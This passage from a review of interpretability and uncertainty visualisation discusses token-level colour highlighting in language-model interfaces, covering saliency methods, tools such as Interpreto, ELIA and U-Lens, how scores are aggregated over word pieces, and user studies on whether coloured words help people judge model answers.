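Here $Z$ is the number of tokens. The values 1, 0, 1, 0 have a penalty of 0.75, while 1, 1, 0, 0 have a penalty of 0.25, so training favours continuous spans. Most sequences ended up with three highlighted spans, with an average length of 51 tokens.

The highlighted parts contained most of the information. When Berman and colleagues weakened each token according to its value, the classifier's accuracy in identifying the genus fell only slightly, from 71.7% to 69.9%. When they reversed the values, it fell to 5.7%. But when they rounded every value to 0 or 1, accuracy dropped to 40.9%. The intermediate values therefore matter, and a reader who ignores faint colours would miss a good deal of information.

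Neighbouring tokens get similar values partly because the penalty rewards similarity. Berman and colleagues judge their maps substantially more interpretable than those from LIME, whose important tokens were scattered across the sequence, but they did not test the maps on readers.

**Links between words.** Highlighting longer spans still can't show that a model compared two parts of a text. Sun gives the example of a fact-checking model that matches the name "Rodney" in a claim with the same name in the evidence. Her thesis describes highlights based on scores for pairs of tokens or pairs of spans. A text of 30 tokens has 900 ordered pairs, counting each token with itself, which is too many to show as background colours. A display would have to show only the strongest links or let the reader select a word to see the words linked to it.

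### How current tools show their scores

Interpreto uses this kind of selection for generated text, where each output token has its own scores. The user clicks on a token, and the tool colours the text before it. In an example from Poché and colleagues, clicking on "models" shows that "language" had the most influence. For classifiers, the tool uses a separate colour for each class, so the user can compare the words that favoured "joy" with those that favoured "sadness".

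Tools also differ in the size of the pieces of text they score. Interpreto can score tokens, words or sentences, and the tool by Tenney and colleagues offers a similar choice. CafGa accepts any segments that don't overlap. It also uses colours that colour-blind people can tell apart.

Poché and colleagues warn users about confirmation bias and about comparing scores from different methods, since those scores can mean different things. They also describe a scenario in which a developer looks for a fault in an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible even where the predictions are wrong. The developer finds the cause, inconsistent class numbering, only by using another kind of explanation.

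A different approach is to move the colours out of the text. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) uses a grid with one cell for every pair of input and output tokens. If all cells are the same size, a long word gets no more colour than a short one.

In ELIA, a second language model also writes a summary, and software checks the summary's claims against the scores. The software confirmed 56 of 61 claims about integrated gradients, though it relies partly on the model that wrote the claims to check those that are not about numbers. According to one summary, the full stop at the end of the prompt has the highest average influence of any token. This might stop a reader from dismissing a deep red full stop, but Eidt and Feldhus did not test it.

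In their study with 18 computer-science students, the grid had the lowest median rating for ease of use, 3 out of 5. Yet even the students with the least experience of language models answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly across the whole tool. They may have understood the grid without finding it easy to use, or the questions may have been easy. The study had no comparison group that worked without the summaries, so it can't show how much the summaries helped.

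Many newer interfaces colour the words of a language model's answer instead of its input, to show how unsure the model was of each word. Readers still have to judge a score from a colour. *U-Lens* (2026) marks uncertain tokens, sentences and longer segments, ranks them in a panel beside the text, and lets users set a threshold for what appears there. The ranked list could help readers who misjudge the shades, because it shows the order of uncertainty directly.

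The old problem of merging word pieces returns here. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities. *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence* (2025) computes uncertainty differently and gives a word the highest value among its pieces. Suppose that a word has three pieces, to which the model gave probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. With averaging, the word's uncertainty is

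$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.3)^{1/3} \approx 0.38$$

The highest value of one minus the probability would be 0.7, nearly twice as much. Taking the maximum therefore favours words split into many pieces, as summing non-negative scores does.

### Do coloured words improve people's decisions?

Villavicencio and colleagues tested their display with 192 people, who answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of a language model. Half of the model's answers were wrong. One group saw the answers without any uncertainty information. A second group saw each word on a red background, which was darker where the model's uncertainty was higher. This group could point at a word to see its exact uncertainty value and could hide the colour of words below a chosen threshold. A third group saw one uncertainty value for the whole answer, and a fourth saw one for each step of the argument.

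Coloured words made people agree with the model more often, in 73% of cases compared with 67% without uncertainty information. But they did so whether the model was right or wrong:

| | No uncertainty information | Coloured words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the model was right | 83% | 89% |
| Agreed when the model was wrong | 52% | 57% |
| Answered correctly overall | 66% | 65% |

The gain when the model was right roughly offset the loss when it was wrong. Some participants used the colours to decide what to check, while others called them "visual noise".

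These results don't show that people misread the colours. Villavicencio and colleagues point out that language models are often overconfident, so a wrong answer may contain little red. Even someone who reads such a map correctly would be reassured.

*HoT* (2025) reports a similar pattern with highlights that have no scores. The language model marks the facts from the question that it uses in its answer. People who saw these highlights recognised correct answers faster, but the highlights also tended to make them accept wrong ones.

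Highlights can lower trust when they mark errors. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people who had thought an answer was accurate trusted it less after colours revealed its mistakes. They also preferred the design that coloured every phrase. But the researchers had written both the answer and its scores by hand, so the colours were probably more reliable than a real system's would be.

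In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (October 2026), Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues showed 166 people two explanations of why a product review was classified as fake or genuine, one using highlighted words and the other written text. Participants rated the text better on average, with scores of 1.33 for satisfaction, 1.31 for understandability and 0.83 for mental effort on a scale from −2 (highlighting much better) to +2 (text much better). One participant asked for "a short note next to the highlights saying why they are relevant".

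The preference is too strong to be chance, but it is hard to say what people preferred. Answers about satisfaction and understandability correlated at 0.99, so participants were probably giving the same overall impression each time.

The two explanations also differed in content. The highlights came from a trained classifier. For the text, Naveed and colleagues instructed a language model to make its own classification of the review and justify it with cues that people had mentioned in interviews, such as excessive detail or repeated praise. The text may therefore explain a different decision than the highlights do. Naveed and colleagues did not assess faithfulness, and participants could not have noticed if the more convincing explanation was less accurate.

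No 2025 or 2026 user study of coloured words in language-model interfaces appears to have controlled for word length. Villavicencio and colleagues describe their averaged scores as length-normalised, but averaging only stops a word's score from being inflated by the number of pieces the word is split into, and a long word still has a larger area of red behind it.

In a medical answer, the mistake may be in the shortest word. If a model is equally unsure of the drug name "hydrochlorothiazide" and the dose "50", the name has 9.5 times as much red area in a monospaced font. Pointing at both would show that their scores are equal, but a reader has to notice the "50" first. A study could test whether word length affects checking by putting the same error in a short word for some participants and a long word for others, keeping the scores equal, and recording how often people check it.
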